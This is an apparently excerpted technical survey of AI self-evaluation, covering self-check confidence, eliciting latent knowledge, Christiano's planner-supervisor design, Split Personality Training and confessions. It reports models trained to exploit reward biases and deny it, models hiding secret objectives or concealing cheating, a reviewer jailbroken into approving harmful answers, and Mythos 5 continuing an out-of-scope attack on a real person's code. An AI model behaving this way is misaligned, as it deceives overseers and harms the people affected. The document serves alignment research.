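Solve training improved the smallest model only slightly, so its results weren't difficult to match. In a majority vote over many attempts on the MATH500 benchmark, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the solve-trained model 54.2% and the judge-trained model 55.2%. Adding the models' own verdicts to the vote raised the judge-trained model's score to 56.4% but lowered the solve-trained model's to 53.0%. Solve training had evidently not made this model's verdicts useful for choosing between answers.

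They also trained single models on both skills. Alternating between periods of solving and periods of judging worked best, raising the share of problems solved to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three models in order of size. Mixing both tasks into every step gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, and the 37.2% is 1.7 points below what that model reached when trained only to solve. Phasic Policy Gradient also did better by separating its two kinds of training in time, although the reasons may differ. The differences are small, and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

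### When a self-check adds to plain confidence

Asking a model to judge its answer in a second prompt requires an extra pass through the model, so it's worth doing only if it adds something to the probabilities the model already gave that answer. Phalod (2026) tested whether it does in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, using multiple-choice questions and five models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights.

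Each model scored the text of every option, and the option with the highest average log-probability per token became its answer. The model then read a prompt asking whether this answer was correct. Its self-check score was

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

where the probabilities are for the next word. Phalod compared this with two measures of plain confidence. One uses the average log-probability per token, and the other uses the total for the whole option, which doesn't correct for length. Both convert the scores into probabilities over the options and take the highest. The table gives AUROC on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

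| Model | ARC, average | ARC, total | ARC, self-check | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, total | TruthfulQA, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
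| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

On the science questions, the self-check was the best signal for three of the five models. If Qwen-7B answers only when the signal is high enough to keep errors at or below 10%, it can answer 46% of the questions with the self-check, 33% with total log-probability, and fewer than 1% with average log-probability.

On TruthfulQA, total log-probability did better than the self-check for every model. At the same 10% error limit, Qwen-7B could answer 12% of the questions using log-probability and 0.3% using the self-check. Phalod suggests that a model's self-check may detect shaky reasoning but miss fluent answers that are false. This is plausible, since a misconception stored in shared weights would affect both the answer and the check. But the two question sets also differ in other ways, so the results don't establish this cause.

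The AUROC comparison with total log-probability isn't exact, because that method also selects its own answers. On the science questions, Phi-2's self-check had the higher AUROC. But among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence scores under each method, the error rate was 39% for the self-check and 33% for total log-probability, probably because total log-probability selected better answers.

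The large gains on science questions may also depend on how the models chose their answers. Qwen-7B was right only 60% of the time under the average-per-token rule. Some of the wrong answers its self-check caught may have been ones the model wouldn't have given if it had worked out the answer itself. Errors it would still make after working out the answer are probably harder for it to detect. The rule hardly worked for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and TinyLlama, which were right only about 28% of the time, so their poor self-checks on ARC are weak evidence about models that can do the task.

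### Prompts, training data and self-preference

If a model finds an error in its own work when given a second prompt, its weights contain enough knowledge to detect that error, given the prompt and whatever the model writes before its verdict. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have succeeded. On TruthfulQA, rewording the self-check as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, from worse than the average log-probability to slightly better. Qwen-7B's score changed by only 0.002. In a more extreme case, Villuri and colleagues' model answered YES every time, but its output scores still separated right conclusions from wrong ones.

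The opposite gap also occurs, where a model judges well but doesn't act on its judgement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) used simulated replays of a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. With enough added evidence that the target was a real outsider, the model usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample.

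Training data can also affect self-judgement. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, to compare questions about material in that data with questions about later events. They report that the models judged their own answers with about 83% accuracy on familiar material and 49% on unfamiliar material. These figures look different when compared with a judge that always gives the same verdict. A judge that always said "right" would be correct as often as the model's answers are, and one that always said "wrong" would be correct the rest of the time.

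| Model | Questions | Self-judgement | Always "right" | Always "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Familiar (academic) | 28.0% | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Unfamiliar (news) | 61.3% | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Familiar (academic) | 83.8% | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Unfamiliar (news) | 54.8% | 43.6% | 56.4% |

The largest model's 83.8% is less than a point above what it would have scored by approving every answer. The smallest model's figures are close to those of a judge that rejects everything, which is why it seems to judge unfamiliar material better. Neither pattern is good evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The choice of questions exaggerates the contrast further. To make sure the later events were unfamiliar, Ye and colleagues kept only questions that all three models had failed in all 11 open-ended attempts.

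The self-verification experiment also scored verdicts by plain accuracy, so some of the smallest model's 16.7-point gain may have come from changing how often it says "correct". Training on labelled verdicts can teach a model new ways to judge, so an improvement doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge and only needed a better prompt.

*Self-preference* is a tendency to rate one's own work above equally good work by others. The overconfident proof writer may be too generous to all proofs rather than to its own in particular, since Shao and colleagues note that models trained only on final answers often accept flawed proofs in general. To test for self-preference, researchers would have to give the same model proofs by other writers that experts had scored the same as its own, and compare its ratings.

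The harm from self-preference depends on how the evaluator is used. If a model adds the same bonus to the score of everything it wrote, the ranking of its own answers doesn't change. But with a bonus of 0.2, its answer that deserves 0.6 would score 0.8 and beat another model's answer that deserves 0.7. More of its flawed plans would also pass a fixed threshold.

A bonus for text that seems familiar would do more damage, because a model has often assigned high probability to its wrong answers. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA means that its self-check usually scored a wrong answer above a right one. Such a bonus could cause this, but so could a shared misconception without any self-preference, since a model that has learned a false answer would approve it whoever wrote it.

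## Arguments about planners judged by a head on the same network

Mathematicians could grade the proofs that DeepSeek's model learned to judge, but a capable AI planner may propose plans that are too complicated for people to grade. Paul Christiano's design, which puts a planner and a supervisor on one network, would matter most for such plans. The argument about the design depends on what the supervisor's head would learn from labels that people can provide.

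### Christiano's planner and supervisor

Christiano described the design in December 2022, in a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. He offered it as a simple version to argue about, and said his favourite plan might be more complicated. One model has two outputs:

- The *planner* proposes plans. Its reward is a person's rating of a plan's consequences, which the person makes with the supervisor's help.
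- The *supervisor* is a head that answers questions about the effects of plans. Its loss depends on a person's judgement of how accurate its answers are.

For example, a person might ask how turning on a machine will affect a room's temperature. The supervisor might give a 30% chance that the temperature will fall and a 70% chance that it will stay the same. The person then questions the supervisor further and compares this answer with alternatives, and the comparison determines the loss.

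The planner and supervisor train on the same episodes, and both losses change the trunk they share. Christiano stressed this when Alfour described the supervisor as a language model with access to a planner's internals. If the planner proposes using a calculator, people first rate that step with the supervisor's help. After the planner uses the calculator, both the planner and the supervisor receive the result.

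Christiano wants the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the planner's implicit beliefs, but he doesn't expect them all to be correct. He reasons that gradient descent could always find a head that reports those beliefs, so it would settle on a different head only if that one had a lower loss, but such a head may exist.

### Whether the supervisor would keep up

Alfour doubted that the supervisor could judge plans unlike any that people had tried. Suppose people and the supervisor can together judge a plan's effects one day ahead. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan that does its damage in the third year. The supervisor has never dealt with such a plan, so it raises no objection, and people approve the plan.

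Christiano replied that the planner has never carried out such a plan either. He argued that some mechanism must let it plan further ahead, perhaps deduction or step-by-step prediction that still works over more steps than in training, and asked why the supervisor couldn't use the same mechanism. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by trial and error, for instance by trying ten teaching techniques from the internet and finding that only the tenth works. Christiano answered that the supervisor learns from the results of those trials too.

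This is a good answer to the worry that the supervisor would lack data, but it doesn't show that the supervisor would learn the right thing from the data. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero played perfectly while its value head badly misjudged some positions, and training a small language model to solve mathematics problems barely improved its ability to judge solutions. A new skill in the planner helps the supervisor only if the supervisor's own training leads it to use that skill.

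Alfour also worried that more and more of the work would happen outside the network, in notes, tools and other programs. Christiano agreed this was possible in principle. Even a model with only pencil and paper could carry out a harmful scheme that its hidden states never represent, and no head could then detect the scheme from those states alone. But he thought AI systems aligned with people's wishes would be better able than we are to deal with this problem.

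His own work is about a narrower failure, in which the planner implicitly understands something about a plan's consequences that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions.

### Two heads that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how this could happen, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. A network predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the network must represent the tampering in some form.

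Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second head, the *reporter*, which shares the trunk and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases that they can judge themselves. Two very different reporters would do well in this training, they argue. A *direct translator* puts the trunk's representation of the room into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude. They say the problem is almost the same for a reinforcement-learning agent, whose trunk has learned facts because they help the agent earn reward.

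Hubinger (2021) makes the same distinction in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. One head translates the question into the terms of the network's model of the world, finds the answer there and translates it back. The other treats the question as a string of characters and looks up how a person would reply to it.

Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 database migration plans like the one in the first section, and in ten of them misses a clash between two steps. The trunk represents both whether a plan will work and whether the reviewer will approve it.

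| Plans | Will the plan work? | Reviewer's label | Honest head | Human-predicting head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 sound plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 390 with an obvious flaw | No | No | No | No |
| 10 with a hidden clash | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The honest head makes ten errors against the labels and the human-predicting head makes none, so training favours the head that will approve every plan with a hidden clash. If the reviewer sets aside the ten difficult plans, both heads fit the remaining 990 labels perfectly and have the same loss. The honest head has the lower loss only if someone finds the ten clashes and corrects the labels.

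A probe trained on the right labels would extract the truth about all 1,000 plans from the network's features, but the supervisor's head isn't trained on those labels.

When the labels fit both readings, the choice may depend on how strongly the trunk represents each fact. Let $t$ be 1 if a plan will work and −1 if it won't, and let $h$ be 1 if the reviewer will approve it and −1 if not. Suppose that the trunk represents $h$ three times as strongly, so a linear head receives $z_1=t$ and $z_2=3h$. Its weights start at zero, and each training step changes them in proportion to the features. On the 990 plans, $z_2$ is always three times $z_1$, so $w_2$ stays three times $w_1$, and the score is

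$$w_1z_1+w_2z_2=w_1t+9w_1h$$

If training stops when a sound plan scores 5, which the logistic function converts to 99.3%, then $w_1=0.5$. A plan with a hidden clash has $t=-1$ and $h=1$, so it scores $-0.5+4.5=4$, and the head gives it a 98.2% chance of working. If the trunk had instead represented $t$ three times as strongly as $h$, the plan would score −4 and the head would give it a 1.8% chance.

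Rewarding a planner according to human ratings strongly encourages it to represent what reviewers will think. The human-predicting head is therefore a more serious risk for Christiano's design than for a network that has learned only to predict the weather.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any conceivable network, however unlikely, on which it would fail. Their counterexamples therefore show that a remedy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on an ordinary language model.

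One group of remedies improves the labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, knowing how they had tampered with it. This penalises a head that predicts what an ordinary observer would conclude. But a head that predicts the best conclusion any person could reach would still fit the labels, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics no person knows. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but explaining what a network has learned might take far more computing power than training it. People could also adopt the network's model of the world, but it might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

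The other group adds a penalty during training that makes the human-predicting head more costly.

| What training penalises | Why it might favour the honest head | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The other head has to contain a whole model of a person | Translation becomes more complex as the trunk grows, but the model of a person doesn't |
| Computing time | The honest head can reuse conclusions the trunk has already reached | Predicting people may be easy on the training questions |
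| Use of features that the trunk computes late | The trunk works out the facts before it works out the video | What people will believe may be settled before the facts are |
| Working with many different trunks | An honest translation fits the details of only one trunk | A bad head can check which trunk it is on and give nonsense answers on any other |
| Inconsistent answers across situations | Predicted human opinions may contradict each other | A bad head can aim for answers that look consistent |

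The counterexample to penalizing late features also shows that attaching an evaluator to a middle layer doesn't guarantee honest answers, though it might have helped with Leela's chess puzzles. In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Partway through its computation, the trunk may already represent that people will see nothing wrong, but not yet whether the theft takes place. A head attached at that point would report that the diamond is safe.

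In 2021 Christiano proposed a different remedy, which trains both heads together. He measures each part of the network by the number of bits needed to describe it. Suppose the model of the world takes $N$ bits, the honest head 10,000 and the human-predicting head 1,000. The human-predicting head is shorter because the model of the world already includes people and how they use language. If training selects the shortest description that fits the labels, it will produce the human-predicting head, since the total is $N+1{,}000$ bits rather than $N+10{,}000$.

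Christiano's idea is to specify both heads and half of the world model first, at a cost of $N/2+11{,}000$ bits. The other half, which includes how people talk, must then make the two heads agree on a set of trusted questions. If only about one in $2^{10{,}000}$ ways of filling it in does so, the requirement supplies 10,000 bits for free, and the total is

$$\left(\tfrac N2+11{,}000\right)+\left(\tfrac N2-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000$$

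The honest head is now at no disadvantage to its rival. To give it an advantage, Christiano would add questions that a simple labelling process gets wrong and a more careful one gets right.

Hubinger found several problems with this. The calculation assumes that dividing the world model into suitable halves requires nothing extra. A network could also use the free condition for something else, such as storing facts about the training data. Hubinger tried to prevent this by requiring the heads to agree on every input a person should be able to understand, whether or not it was in the training data. But a network can then easily satisfy the requirement by modelling people who understand nothing, a problem he considers basically fatal to that version.

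A more recent remedy is to keep the flawed feedback but tell the model how flawed it is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned $s$, a measure of how easily the grader was swayed. A label in the prompt described $s$, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. At test time, the label described a grader with $s=0$, who couldn't be swayed.

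The false-positive rate averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for training without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Only six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three kept agreeing with users. The test is also easier than the planner's problem, because the model trained on many examples with $s$ below 1, where the reward favoured the truth. A planner's supervisor would need honest answers to questions that no grader could have judged during the planner's training.

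### Probes on models that give wrong answers on purpose

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested whether a simple head predicts the truth or the model's output when the two differ. They used 12 datasets to fine-tune 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They then trained probes on hidden states from Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. On the Alice prompts, a probe for the truth and a probe for the model's output fit the labels equally well, as the two heads do on the 990 migration plans.

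The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. As a hypothetical example of 89% recovery, if a model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.35 with Bob, the probe would reach $0.35+0.89\times0.60\approx0.88$ on the Bob prompts.

So simple probes mostly found the truth, although their training data didn't require this. This is the most direct evidence here against the assumption that a head will copy whatever produced its labels.

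Alice is always right, so the experiment can't distinguish a probe that reads the truth from one that reads what Alice would say. The difference matters for planners, because the second probe would be a human-predicting head whose human never made mistakes. Fine-tuning on Alice's answers also taught the models to answer this kind of question correctly, which probably made the answers easier for the probe to find. A planner's trunk would have no such training on facts that people can't label. A harder test would have Alice make mistakes on some questions that the model can answer, leave those questions out of the probe's training, and check whether the probe repeats her mistakes.

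### Split Personality Training

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave language models an extra set of LoRA weights for reviewing their own answers. The model answers with these weights off. The program then switches them on and adds an instruction to review the answer, and the model writes a review ending in PASS or FAIL. Training these weights can't change how the model answers, so in this respect the method resembles a stop-gradient.

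Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided the labels. It wrote each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one encouraging a fault such as flattery. The model being trained answered under one of them, and Claude reviewed the answer knowing which prompt had produced it. This is similar to having the vault's operator write the labels, because Claude knew something that a reader of the answer alone would not. The full set had 28,321 examples from six models on 11 topics.

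The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise by Anthropic. It had been trained to exploit made-up biases in a reward model, for example by mentioning countries' populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers exploited a bias.

| Reviewer | When the extra weights are active | Training answers from | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
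|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Never | None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama | Never | None | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with extra weights | While rereading and reviewing | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The model with extra weights | While rereading and reviewing | The model itself | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| The model with extra weights | Only while reviewing | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
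| The model with extra weights | Only while reviewing | The model itself | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

Dietz and colleagues compare 96% accuracy with a baseline of nearly 0%, but the baseline figure is accuracy on biased answers only. The model without the extra weights has an average accuracy of 50%, because it passes every answer.

The comparison with ordinary Llama also mixes two differences, because ordinary Llama had neither knowledge of the made-up biases nor training as a reviewer. Giving it the same training would show how much of the 24-point gap comes from inside knowledge. Some of it must, because the reviews often named the exact bias and even the fictional Oxford study behind it. The reviewer wasn't just repeating what Claude had taught it, since none of its training examples contained those biases.

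The knowledge seems to be more in the model's weights than in the hidden states from the original answer. The reviewer did better when it reread the whole conversation with the extra weights on than when they were active only during the review, where it used the same hidden states that had produced the answer. It could also list many of its biases in an empty conversation, with no answer to examine. So the result supports giving an evaluator a copy of the policy's weights, but it is weaker evidence for a small head on the policy's original features.

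A direct comparison with probes supports the same conclusion. On Qwen3-14B, a linear probe agreed with the labels on 88.2% of new examples from familiar topics and 81.0% from unfamiliar ones. The trained reviewer agreed with them on 93.9% and 90.6%. The reviewer had many more trainable weights than the probe and could write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Either advantage could explain the difference.

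Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much a review draws on the model's own earlier reasoning. They swapped the system prompts so that each answer appeared with the wrong one. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for a Gemma reviewer trained on and judging Gemma's answers, and by 4.5 points for another Gemma reviewer trained on and judging Qwen's answers. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. But the two sets of answers could differ in how much they reveal about their prompts, so this is a rough estimate at best.

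The reviewer was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless it had trained on that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. A planner could likewise produce a flawed plan without representing the flaw, and in that case even an honest head could not report it.

The biases were also easy to report. The reviewer could name the fictional study, so the model had probably stored the facts in a form close to ordinary language. The reporter in the vault has to translate knowledge that may have no counterpart in human terms, which this experiment doesn't test.

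### Confessions and trained self-reports

In OpenAI's work on confessions (December 2025), a model writes a separate report on its conduct after its main answer. Dietz and colleagues write that the reward for an honest confession is separate from the reward for the task, and that few cases of misbehaviour went unreported.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a faulty test by cheating. If a confession cancels that reward, the model gets 0 for confessing and 1 for keeping quiet, so training teaches it to hide the cheating. If the two rewards are separate, so that the task reward stays at 1 and an accurate confession earns another 1, the model gets 2 for confessing and 1 for keeping quiet.

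Separate rewards remove the incentive to conceal flaws, but a grader still has to decide which confessions are accurate. If the grader misses a flaw, a false statement that the plan is sound earns full reward. The two-heads problem therefore remains for any flaw the grader can't recognise.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, used labels known to be correct. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 factual questions. In half of the conversations the model answers correctly, and in the other half it gives a wrong answer the researchers had prepared. Afterwards, in both cases, it says truthfully whether its answer was true.

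They tested the model on long tasks in which the system prompt gave it a secret objective, such as sending a user a suspicious link, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The F1 score, which is high only if the model admits most secret objectives and rarely admits one it doesn't have, rose from 0 to 0.98. When asked follow-up questions, the model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

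It is encouraging that honesty about school-level facts carried over to a very different setting. But the secret objective was written in the model's prompt, so the training made the model report information it already had in words and didn't change its ability to find information. The model also admitted objectives whether or not it had achieved them, so its reports are evidence of what it was told to do, not of what its actions would cause.

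### Choices in wiring a self-evaluating planner

These designs differ in who supplies the labels and in what each kind of training can change. In the table, "planner" means whichever part of the system produces plans or answers.

| Design | Source of the evaluator's labels | Does the evaluator's gradient enter the planner's trunk? | Does the planner train on the evaluator's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
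| Christiano's planner and supervisor | People, with the supervisor's help | Yes | Yes, through people's ratings |
| Probe on a quirky model | Known correct answers | No | No |
| Split Personality Training | A model that knows which prompt was used | No | No |
| Confessions | A separate reward for honesty | Yes | No |
| Self-report fine-tuning | Mistakes that researchers prepared | Yes | No |

The source of the labels matters most for honesty, because it determines whether a head that predicts human opinions gets a lower loss than an honest one. The encouraging experiments all used labels from someone who knew more than an ordinary reader, or tested the model on facts that the researchers had planted. Christiano's design has to work where neither is possible. The supervisor may help people catch more flaws, but if it has learned to predict their opinions, it will tend to confirm what they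 already believe.

Letting the evaluator's gradient into the trunk can add information that training on planning alone would leave out. If the labels are flawed, it can also strengthen features that predict the reviewer's judgments, like $h$ in the small example. A stop-gradient prevents this, and experiments with detached critics suggest that a head can still learn useful predictions from features it can't change. But if the planner's reward comes from the same reviewers, the planner's loss will strengthen those features anyway. Moving the evaluator to a separate network wouldn't necessarily help either, since Go programs with separate weights had the same blind spots.

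Training a planner on the score from a head on its own network can make that score less reliable. How directly training can distort the score depends on the design. POISE avoids the most direct form of distortion by taking each response's baseline from a different response. In Christiano's design, a person's judgment comes between the supervisor's answer and the planner's reward, which helps only when that person can tell that an answer is wrong.

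Split Personality Training keeps the reviewer's verdict out of the model's training, but the reviewer still reads text written by the model and its users. An automated attacker got the reviewer to approve harmful answers after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about jailbreaks to the review instruction protected a Qwen model through 50 further attempts, but none of the five variations that Dietz and colleagues tried protected a Gemma model. A developer who used such verdicts to approve plans would need to test the reviewer against plans written to mislead it, even if the planner had never trained on the reviewer's score.
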